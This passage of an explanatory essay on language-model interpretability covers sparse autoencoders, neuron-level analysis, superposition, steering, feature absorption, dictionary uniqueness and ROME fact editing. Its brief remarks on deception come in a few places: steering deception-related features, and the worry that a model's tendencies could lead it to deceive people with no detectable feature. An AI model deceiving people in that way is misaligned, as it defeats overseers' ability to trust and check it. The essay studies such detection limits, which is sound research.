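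Bushnaq also explained why published scores looked better. An autoencoder that captured only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features might still raise the prediction loss by only a small fraction of a unit. In a good model, however, lowering the loss by that much takes a great deal of training. The missing part could be further features that a better dictionary would find, or activity that no sparse dictionary describes. In the second case, only part of what the model does would use a discrete code. The variance figures can't distinguish these possibilities.

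According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components, but over the past year it has turned to work with more immediate uses in safety.

### Changing a feature

Templeton and colleagues set two requirements for their interpretation of a feature. When the feature is active, the concept they assign to it should reliably be present in the text, and changing the feature's strength should change the model's behaviour to match. These requirements are close to Millière and Buckner's information and use conditions.

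For the first requirement, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well each feature's description matched pieces of text that activated it. A score of 0 meant that the description was irrelevant, and 3 meant that it cleanly identified the text. The test covered features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, which the researchers had chosen because they were easy to describe. Because the test used only text that activated the feature, a feature could score 3 every time and still be inactive for half of all mentions of the bridge. A high score therefore doesn't show that the feature is the model's only representation of that concept.

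The second requirement calls for an intervention. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations and let the model continue. Templeton and colleagues found that steering changed behaviour in line with how they had interpreted the features, including those related to deception and flattery. The results depend on the size of the multiple, or steering strength. When Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, it found a range of strengths in which steering worked for all of them without much loss of general ability.

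Successful steering is weaker evidence than it seems that a direction stands for a concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks when used separately, but towards a third, unrelated task when added together. If directions simply stood for concepts, a longer vector would mean more of the same concept, and the sum of two vectors would mean both concepts.

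Hewitt's vectors show that an effect at one strength can't establish what a direction means, but they were trained to behave oddly, so they aren't evidence that the directions a model ordinarily uses behave this way. Autoencoder features have better support when both tests agree. An autoencoder found the Golden Gate Bridge feature from the model's activations alone, and a direction found that way would be unlikely to make the model talk about the bridge by accident.

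### A fairer comparison with neurons

The case for autoencoders also depended on how badly single neurons did. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons measured the wrong thing. In a layer of hidden neurons, a matrix $D$ turns the neurons' activations $h$ into the vector $m = Dh$ that the layer adds to the running total. Earlier work compared autoencoder features with the entries of $m$, which are arbitrary axes because nothing in the architecture gives them a special status. The entries of $h$, by contrast, correspond to the neurons themselves, each with its own activation function.

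Arora and colleagues tested the difference on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron matters and 40 new pairs to check the result. They kept the most important neurons as the circuit and set the rest to their average activations. If $m(C)$ is the model's average preference for the right verb with only circuit $C$ working normally, then

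$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full})-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\text{full})$ is the preference of the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every neuron is at its average. If these are 5 and 1 and the circuit alone gives 4.6, the faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness is the same fraction when the circuit is at its average and everything else works normally, and it should be close to 0.

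Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of $m$. Autoencoder features still did slightly better than neurons, but the difference disappeared when the researchers used a more accurate method of estimating importance. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The low completeness score also means that the remaining neurons did not compensate for the loss of these neurons, whereas later layers did compensate in McGrath and colleagues' experiment.

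For a two-step question, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, they found small groups of neurons for the separate steps. Changing the neurons for the city-to-state step changed the answer. Neurons also have an advantage unrelated to sparsity. They are parts of the model, so there is no reconstruction error to explain.

A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, but it doesn't show that those neurons do nothing else. Any of the 200 neurons for verb agreement could also help with Korean text. Testing whether neurons are less mixed than Bricken and colleagues thought requires studying what individual neurons do across many kinds of text.

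### Neurons with one main job

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published preliminary estimates of this kind in October 2026. Many current models let hidden neurons take negative as well as positive values, and he counts the two signs separately, calling each a neuron pole. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

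When two features share a neuron by using opposite directions, as in the toy model, Cammarata would count two clean poles. A layer in superposition could therefore represent up to twice as many features as it has neurons and still get a perfect score.

He also re-examined the best-known evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, so the example fails the use condition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he also says that a famous neuron responds to both cats and cars because both contain a V shape.

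Many neurons near the end of InceptionV1 were hard to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture rather than a shortage of neurons. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but not to unrelated things. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons wasn't what made InceptionV1's neurons so hard to interpret, at least in this kind of network.

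The language-model figures are harder to assess because they depend on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job that grew. A Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until he noticed that it often fired when the next word was "boat". Both explanations are plausible, but a determined interpreter can connect almost any two things. He accepts that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and treats it as a rough guide. *Media Monitor* also reports objections from Chris Potts, who regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and from Jacob Hilton, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

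A better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts its behavior. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to help write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random passages with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that this kind of repair could undo. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

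The descriptions work best for strong activations, so it matters whether the weak ones do anything. The model in this study is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that this left an extra, always-on expert untouched. With that expert included, the same removal rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

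The reply also applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A full account of a single token would therefore involve more neurons in the largest model. These results don't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job, which the reply leaves for a later study.

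### What a neuron adds

A neuron can also look mixed because researchers consider only what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes "John" to the output.

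This neuron is a single vehicle by the criterion Martínez reports, because it affects later processing in the same way on both occasions. It would count as polysemantic if described only by its inputs.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This matters for superposition because a neuron always adds the same vector, varying only its strength and sign. In the pentagon, for example, a neuron whose axis lies along the direction of feature 1 adds 1 to the reading of feature 1, but it also adds 0.309 to the readings of two other features and subtracts 0.809 from the remaining two. Other neurons have to cancel these side effects. If hidden neurons in language models shared features in this way, they should often contribute to unrelated concepts together. In a layer with thousands of neurons, however, each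 side effect could be very small, and a method that selects the strongest contributions might miss it.

Researchers can also use neurons for some of the tasks they use trained dictionaries for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

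### How much superposition is left

The 2026 results weaken the claim that hidden neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures, and therefore the claim that researchers must train a dictionary before they can study a model. They also remove some well-known examples of superposition. The 2023 ratings of the small model with 512 neurons may still be correct, since newer models and better tools may both have contributed to the difference.

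The results are much less informative about the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues looked for features. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the hidden neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the residual stream has a much greater need for compression.

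Even if each neuron in a model has one clear function, the residual stream can still carry features in superposition, and may even have to. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 hidden neurons, or 458,752 in all, and each neuron adds a vector to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of these vectors can be at right angles to one another, so most must overlap with others. Some overlaps are harmless because many neurons have related functions. But if the neurons have more than 4,096 independent functions between them, the residual stream has to carry some of their outputs in superposition.

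Weight superposition also remains. The neuron for "John" has one effect, but a fact about software and a fact about the Bible both depend on its weights. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The fact is spread across neurons in an intelligible way, but it shares those neurons with other facts.

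Ramsey and colleagues restricted their 1990 argument to networks whose individual hidden units do not stand for anything recognisable. If Cammarata is right, large language models don't meet that condition, so the argument as stated doesn't cover them. The reasoning about shared weights could still apply, because two facts that share recognisable neurons also share those neurons' weights.

### From features to beliefs

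Even a complete dictionary, with a separate direction or neuron for every feature, would contain entries for concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and a concept is not a belief. Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which finds the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which finds its attitudes to propositions. On a standard view, the proposition that the bridge is large is composed of concepts, including that of the bridge, but a list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active when a system represents "Kill humans" and when it represents "Don't kill humans".

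There are too many propositions for a dictionary to have an entry for each one. With 10,000 kinds of thing and 1,000 properties, a network needs 11,000 features to represent each separately. It would need 10 million to represent every pairing, nearly as many as remained active in the largest Claude dictionary, and that covers only the simplest statements. Most propositions would have to be combinations of features, like the green square in Olah's compositional code. To find them, researchers would need to know how the model marks which property belongs to which thing. A plain list of active features omits these pairings, but Smolensky's sums of outer products are one way for a network to represent them.

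Even if researchers found a feature for a complete proposition, they would also have to work out the system's attitude toward it. A system might represent that a war has broken out because it believes this, has a war as a goal, or is supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers stresses that these attitudes lead to very different actions, but a feature for the proposition could be active in all three cases.

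Features are also momentary, and Block and Jackson's reply about lasting dispositions helps only a little. The disposition to activate the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is at most a lasting ability to represent the bridge. A person who thinks the bridge is in Paris has that ability too. A lasting belief about the bridge's location would have to involve the weights that connect the bridge with a place, and a dictionary of activations doesn't isolate those weights.

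Chalmers's programme requires less than the 1990 argument did. He proposes "thought logging", a continuous record of a system's most relevant attitudes, and he is willing to replace ordinary beliefs and desires with broader categories. Under these, even a thermostat may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim at 70. He also counts map-like representations, in which it isn't always possible to change one piece of information without changing others. So a successful log would show that a system has attitudes in this generalised sense, but not that each attitude is functionally discrete.

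For beliefs in use, though, researchers could use separate features to answer a question that Ramsey and colleagues thought made no sense: which belief led to a conclusion. Suppose that Clouseau were a language model and that researchers had identified what represents the cancelled train and the closed hotel. They might find the train's representation active just before the conclusion and the hotel's inactive. If the conclusion then disappeared when they removed the train's representation and held the hotel's fixed, they would have good evidence that he used his belief about the train, even if the two representations shared weights. But they could not tell from the recorded activations whether he also had an idle belief about the hotel or no belief about it at all.

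## Whether there is one correct set of features

If researchers found a representation of the cancelled train in Clouseau's activations, someone could ask whether an equally good analysis would have found something else. For many parts of many models, the work on autoencoders and neurons supports the claim that people can split a network's activations into pieces they understand. A further claim is that the network itself uses one such split, and that any rival is at best another way of describing that split.

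The second claim needs separate evidence. A split can be unique if the parts have to meet a strict enough requirement. For example, 60 can be written as a sum in many ways, such as 20 + 40 or 25 + 35, none of which gives its true parts, but it can be written as a product of primes in only one way. For features, the usual requirement is sparsity.

### When a sparse description is unique

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparsity can be strict enough. Suppose that every data point is a sum of at most $k$ directions from a dictionary of $m$, each at some strength, and that two conditions hold:

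- Two different descriptions with at most $k$ active directions never give the same data point. This is the spark condition.
- The data include enough varied examples of every combination of $k$ directions.

Then any other dictionary of $m$ directions that reproduces the data exactly, with at most $k$ active at a time, is the original with its entries reordered or rescaled.

When few features are active at a time, the geometry of the data limits which dictionaries can fit it. If only one feature is ever active, the data lie along $m$ lines, and any successful dictionary must contain those lines. If two are active at a time, the data lie in planes, one for each pair. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 only along the direction of feature 1. Another dictionary must produce the same planes from pairs of its own directions, so it must include the lines where they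 meet. The matrix memory that stored two different lists of items equally well had no such constraint.

With ten features, two active at a time, there are 45 pairs, and three random examples of each are enough for the theorem's guarantee to hold. An autoencoder for a language model might have a dictionary of 16,384 directions with 64 active at once, which gives more than $10^{180}$ combinations, but it might train on only a billion examples. The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, so fewer may be enough, but it offers no guarantee at this scale.

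The spark condition is less of a problem. It requires at least $2k$ dimensions, and almost any choice of directions then meets it. The pentagon fails with two active features because it has only two neurons, but the small language model GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, well above the 128 needed for 64 active features. Trained directions are not random, though, and some may lie close together.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*, relaxed the other conditions. If the data contain small errors, the recovered directions are wrong by an amount proportional to those errors. The data also don't have to include every combination of features, provided that, among other requirements, for each feature, no other feature appears in every combination that contains it.

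Their result also covers dictionaries that are somewhat too large. Suppose 100 features form a ten-by-ten grid, and the features in each row and each column occur together. A dictionary of 110 entries that fits the data must still contain at least 90 of the original features. But the size must have some limit, because a dictionary with one entry for every data point always fits perfectly. Nobody knows the right size for a language model.

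### Features that split and features with gaps

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for encoded text. This feature splitting is compatible with a single correct set of features, since that set might include both broad and narrow ones.

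A related effect is harder to accommodate. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features that form a hierarchy, such as "starts with S" and the word "short". An accurate description of "short" would use both features. If their directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the autoencoder's penalty for activating both is $2\lambda$. A single direction halfway between them, at strength 1.41, reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours absorption, in which the "short" feature includes "starts with S" and the separate "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short".

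Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect with four known features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a narrow feature could occur only together with a broad one, it absorbed the broad feature's direction, and the autoencoder still recovered the remaining two features correctly. This fits Garfinkle and Hillar's condition. Every example that contains the narrow feature also contains the broad one, so the data do not determine how to separate their directions.

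They then looked at Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. One autoencoder feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. A probe had found a direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature overlapped with this direction only about a fifth as much as the first feature did, but it was about five times as active. Removing the "short" feature made the model much less able to give the word's first letter. Removing only the part of it that did not point along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

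Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. A researcher who read only the strongest examples of the S feature would not notice the gap, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to detect, say, deception. But absorption doesn't rule out a correct set of features. In the experiment with four features, the researchers had built in a correct set, and the autoencoder missed it.

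### Taking "Einstein" apart

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a correct, or canonical, set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness and atomicity on eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries.

One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to insert features from a larger one. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that makes it worse duplicates something already there. A dictionary of 1,536 entries had 657 with no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One was for the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, against 0.29 for the larger one. So the smaller dictionaries are incomplete,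 and the larger ones add new information as well as dividing the same material more finely.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken into smaller features. It trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries, as if those directions were activations. The second autoencoder described each direction with about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

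Optimising for sparsity favours compound features in larger dictionaries. Eight features, four for colour and four for shape, can describe Olah's sixteen coloured shapes, but each description needs two of them. A dictionary with sixteen features can have one for each coloured shape, so each description needs only one.

The Einstein result is weaker evidence of compounds than it looks. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of what distinguishes "Einstein" is missing from the list. Overlap between directions also doesn't show that one feature is made of others. In Prieto and colleagues' network, "December" overlapped with "Christmas" because the two words often occur together, not because Christmas is a component of December. Leask and colleagues remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary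 sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

If there were one correct dictionary and training found it, an autoencoder would learn the same dictionary from any random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two autoencoders on the language model Pythia 160M that started from different random weights. Both had 32,768 entries and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

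They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other and counted a pair as shared if its reading directions and its writing directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This test is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but the dictionaries still shared only 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one autoencoder appeared in none of the others.

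Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary had an overlap of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations and shouldn't be mistaken for a list of the features the model uses.

A larger experiment makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. They matched only writing directions and let several features share a counterpart, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 42%. The results depended on how the autoencoder kept its descriptions sparse.

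| How the autoencoder limits active features | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Several fixed limits at once | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Fixed limit of 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The share of unstable features fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Removing a group of stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Word fragments were mentioned in 39% of the explanations of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

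The more accurate autoencoders in this table are less stable, but that trade-off is avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed duplicates, built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

They also found that the unstable features rarely reappeared individually but together occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. An experiment with known features shows how this can happen. Of 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 had directions of their own and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature they learned for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The 20 cannot meet the spark condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.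 GPT-2's unstable features are a much milder case, since they occupy a region far larger than a plane. Its effective size is around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable features.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest why some regions have no preferred directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, concepts such as temperature, colour and the day of the week lie along curves or surfaces. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. Suppose hue is a circle in a plane. Four directions spaced 90 degrees apart can describe every hue with at most two active at once, and they still can if we rotate all four by ten degrees. Two autoencoders could therefore learn different directions and both describe the circle correctly.

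Someone who believes in a single correct inventory could therefore revise it to include curves and regions as well as directions. The evidence so far fits this better than a list of directions alone. But agreement between runs doesn't prove the inventory correct, because all 96 autoencoders had similar training objectives and could share an error. Absorption, for example, lowers the penalty whatever the starting weights are, so a "short" feature that includes "starts with S" should reappear very reliably.

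### Readable features in untrained networks

A readable dictionary might also reflect the text more than the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model explained each feature, and the researchers measured how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

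The scores carried some information, since they fell to near chance in a control where each word produced a new random vector every time it occurred. A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar activations, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word, and the feature is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Only in the trained networks did features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features.

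So a good explanation of a feature is poor evidence that the network learned it. In Millière and Buckner's terms, these features meet the information condition, but a random network makes no sensible use of them. Stability across runs is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random version of GPT-2, hardly any features were stable, although many still had high explanation scores. The stable features of the trained model must therefore depend partly on what it learned.

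### Causal tests need limits

Interventions might let us choose between rival sets of features. Geiger and colleagues match the variables of a simple algorithm to states of the network, then swap those states between runs. A wrong set of variables should fail this test.

The result of matching a network to an algorithm depends on which mappings researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if any mapping is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm. In experiments, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something, even though those models could not do the task.

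A flexible enough mapping can match a network to an algorithm because it can work like a lookup table. If every input leaves the network in a different state, the mapping can identify the input from the state and assign the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. To change a variable, it looks up another state that leads to the required output. The mapping then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only supplies distinct states and a range of outputs.

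The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as directions. This limit has some basis, because the next layer can read a direction in one step. But it builds an assumption about how networks represent things into the test, so passing the test can't confirm that assumption. The limit also doesn't always leave one answer. In the matrix memory, both lists of items correspond to directions, and both pass.

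### Realists, pluralists and pragmatists

Realists about features think each network has one correct set of them. The strongest version of this view, the strong feature hypothesis, is that everything a network represents has its own direction, and each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. A large enough catalogue of features would then describe the network completely. Some hopes for AI safety depend on this. As Paulo and Belrose note, researchers have suggested that listing every feature might let them check that a model will never lie.

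Many features seem to be directions, but it is doubtful that all are, partly because it is unclear which concepts are simple enough to be dictionary entries. "Dog" could be one concept or a compound of breeds, and feature splitting suggests that the size of the dictionary determines which. A network may also use intermediate quantities, such as the number of steps left in a calculation, that match nothing in the text and make sense only to someone who knows the calculation.

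A network can also behave as if it knew a rule that it does not represent anywhere. A model might write "an" before "apple", "egg" and "orange" because separate weights handle each word, without any state that represents "the next word begins with a vowel". Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A catalogue of features would omit this knowledge, even though it guides what the model does. The catalogue could also miss deception, if a model's tendencies together led it to deceive people without any state that represented deceiving them.

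A more modest realism takes neurons as the units. According to Cammarata, a network's own mechanisms are its readable building blocks. Neurons don't depend on autoencoder training, so the problems of seeds and absorption don't arise. Shone and Dunlap add that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, which suggests that its meaning doesn't depend much on its layer. But neurons are privileged only in the layers that contain them, and the residual stream has none. Sparsity doesn't favour neurons over autoencoder features either, since Arora and colleagues found that the two gave about equally small circuits.

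Pluralists reject the demand for a single kind of unit. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that a language model has several kinds of vehicle, in several formats. Some contents are represented by directions, which may be spread over many neurons, and others by relations between activations. For example, an attention head compares the activations of two words by a dot product, so how close they are can represent something. Mallory holds that a relation represents something only if some operation uses it, and that older recurrent networks had no operation for comparing words in this way.

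If this is right, even a perfect dictionary of directions would be incomplete, because it would list what is represented at each word but leave out the relations that attention uses. Pluralism is still compatible with some kinds of realism. A hiking map represents a village by a symbol and the village's distance from the river by a gap on the paper. The list of symbols and the list of distances are both correct and don't conflict. Likewise, there could be one correct list for each kind of representational vehicle.

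Two dictionaries are real rivals when they describe the same activations in the same format. In that case, Leask and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose, recommend choosing whichever is more useful. Someone studying how a model handles chemistry may want a feature for each element, while someone studying how it recognises scientific writing may want one for chemistry as a whole. Still, not all dictionaries are equally good. Population counts by age and by county can both be accurate, but a count that leaves out half the population is wrong for any purpose. A dictionary can fail in the same way, by missing "make sure" or by having a gap at "short".

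The evidence suggests that whether there is one correct set depends on the features. When they occur in many different combinations and each have their own direction, sparsity can identify one set, and independent runs find largely the same one. But if features are nested or vary continuously, the activations may not determine a single set of directions, and choosing one for a particular purpose loses nothing.

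For Clouseau, it may not matter much which dictionary is correct. One might have a single entry for "the train is cancelled", and another might have separate entries for trains and for cancellation. Researchers could run the freezing experiment with each. If they found every time that he relied on the train and not the hotel, the verdict would not depend on the choice of dictionary. In the matrix memory, it did depend on which list of items one chose.

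## Whether one stored item can be changed while the rest stay as they were

During a nap, Henry forgot where his keys were and nothing else. A network whose facts share weights could do the same only if some change to those weights removed one fact and left the others intact. In the matrix memory, subtracting item 1's product did this. A network trained by backpropagation doesn't store its facts as a list of products that can be subtracted, so researchers have had to test how independently its facts can be changed.

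### New sums that erased old ones

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a discouraging early result, which McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989. They first taught a network 17 additions involving 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it answered all of them correctly, they trained it on 17 additions involving 2 and kept testing it on the old ones. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and after 15 rounds the network got none right. The two sets shared 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, and at first the network got worse even at these.

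A network that learns new items can abruptly lose the ones it learned before, which is called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. People forget much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it had lost nearly all of the first list at the point where people still remembered about half. A network that practised both lists together learned both, so it had enough capacity for them.

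The damage came from how the network learned. Each adjustment reduces the error on the current example without accounting for errors on old examples that no longer appear. The experiment therefore tests the training as much as the storage, and the damage doesn't show that the network failed to store items separately.

The network may also have forgotten less than its answers suggest. McCloskey and Cohen counted an answer as lost if any output unit was off by 0.5 or more. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. It often relearned very quickly, so its weights must have retained something useful. Later work found cases where more was lost.

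French's remedy was to reduce the overlap between hidden patterns by slightly raising the activation of the most active units and lowering that of the others. This reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many patterns, but such sparse patterns generalise less well, as expected if generalisation depends on overlap. Prior training helps too. When a network has already learned a random sample from a highly regular domain, new examples resemble old ones and cause little forgetting.

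French also describes rats that may forget catastrophically. They learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again, and they switched back to 40 no faster than they had switched to 8. Rats that had first learned both delays together could later switch quickly between them.

### Rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to change a single fact in a language model without retraining it. They treat the matrix $W$ through which a layer's hidden neurons add to the residual stream as a much larger version of the matrix memory, with the neurons' activations as the key and the added vector as the value. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, has three steps. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, for example:

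1. Run the model on about 50 short texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the hidden neurons' activations at the last token of the name. This average is the key $k_*$.
2. Search for a vector that, if the layer produced it at that token, would make the model complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". A penalty discourages vectors that change what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. The result is the value $v_*$.
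3. Change the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}.$$

The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the new output minus the old one. The change to $W$ is an outer product, so it has rank one, like each stored item in the matrix memory. It generally alters nearly every weight.

The matrix $C$ limits the edit's side effects on other facts. It is the sum of the outer products of other keys with themselves, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. Suppose that keys have only two entries, the fact to change has the key (1, 0), and a second fact has the key (0.6, 0.8). Without $C$, the edit would move the second fact's output by 60% of the intended change. With $C$ computed from these two keys, $C^{-1}k_*$ is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0, so the second fact's output does not change.

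Adding a third fact with the key (0, 1) makes it impossible to change the first fact without changing at least one of the others, because no direction in a plane is perpendicular to both of their keys. The formula then moves the second fact by 37% of the intended change and the third by 29% in the opposite direction. No such edit can disturb the other facts less, as measured by the sum of squared changes. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but they also store a great many facts.

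Meng and colleagues tested single edits on CounterFact, a collection of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, both for the original wording and for paraphrases. They also checked whether the true answer still had the higher probability for neighbours, which are similar subjects that shared the original answer.

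| Model | Treatment | New answer preferred | Also in paraphrases | Neighbours still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Ordinary further training | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Ordinary further training | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

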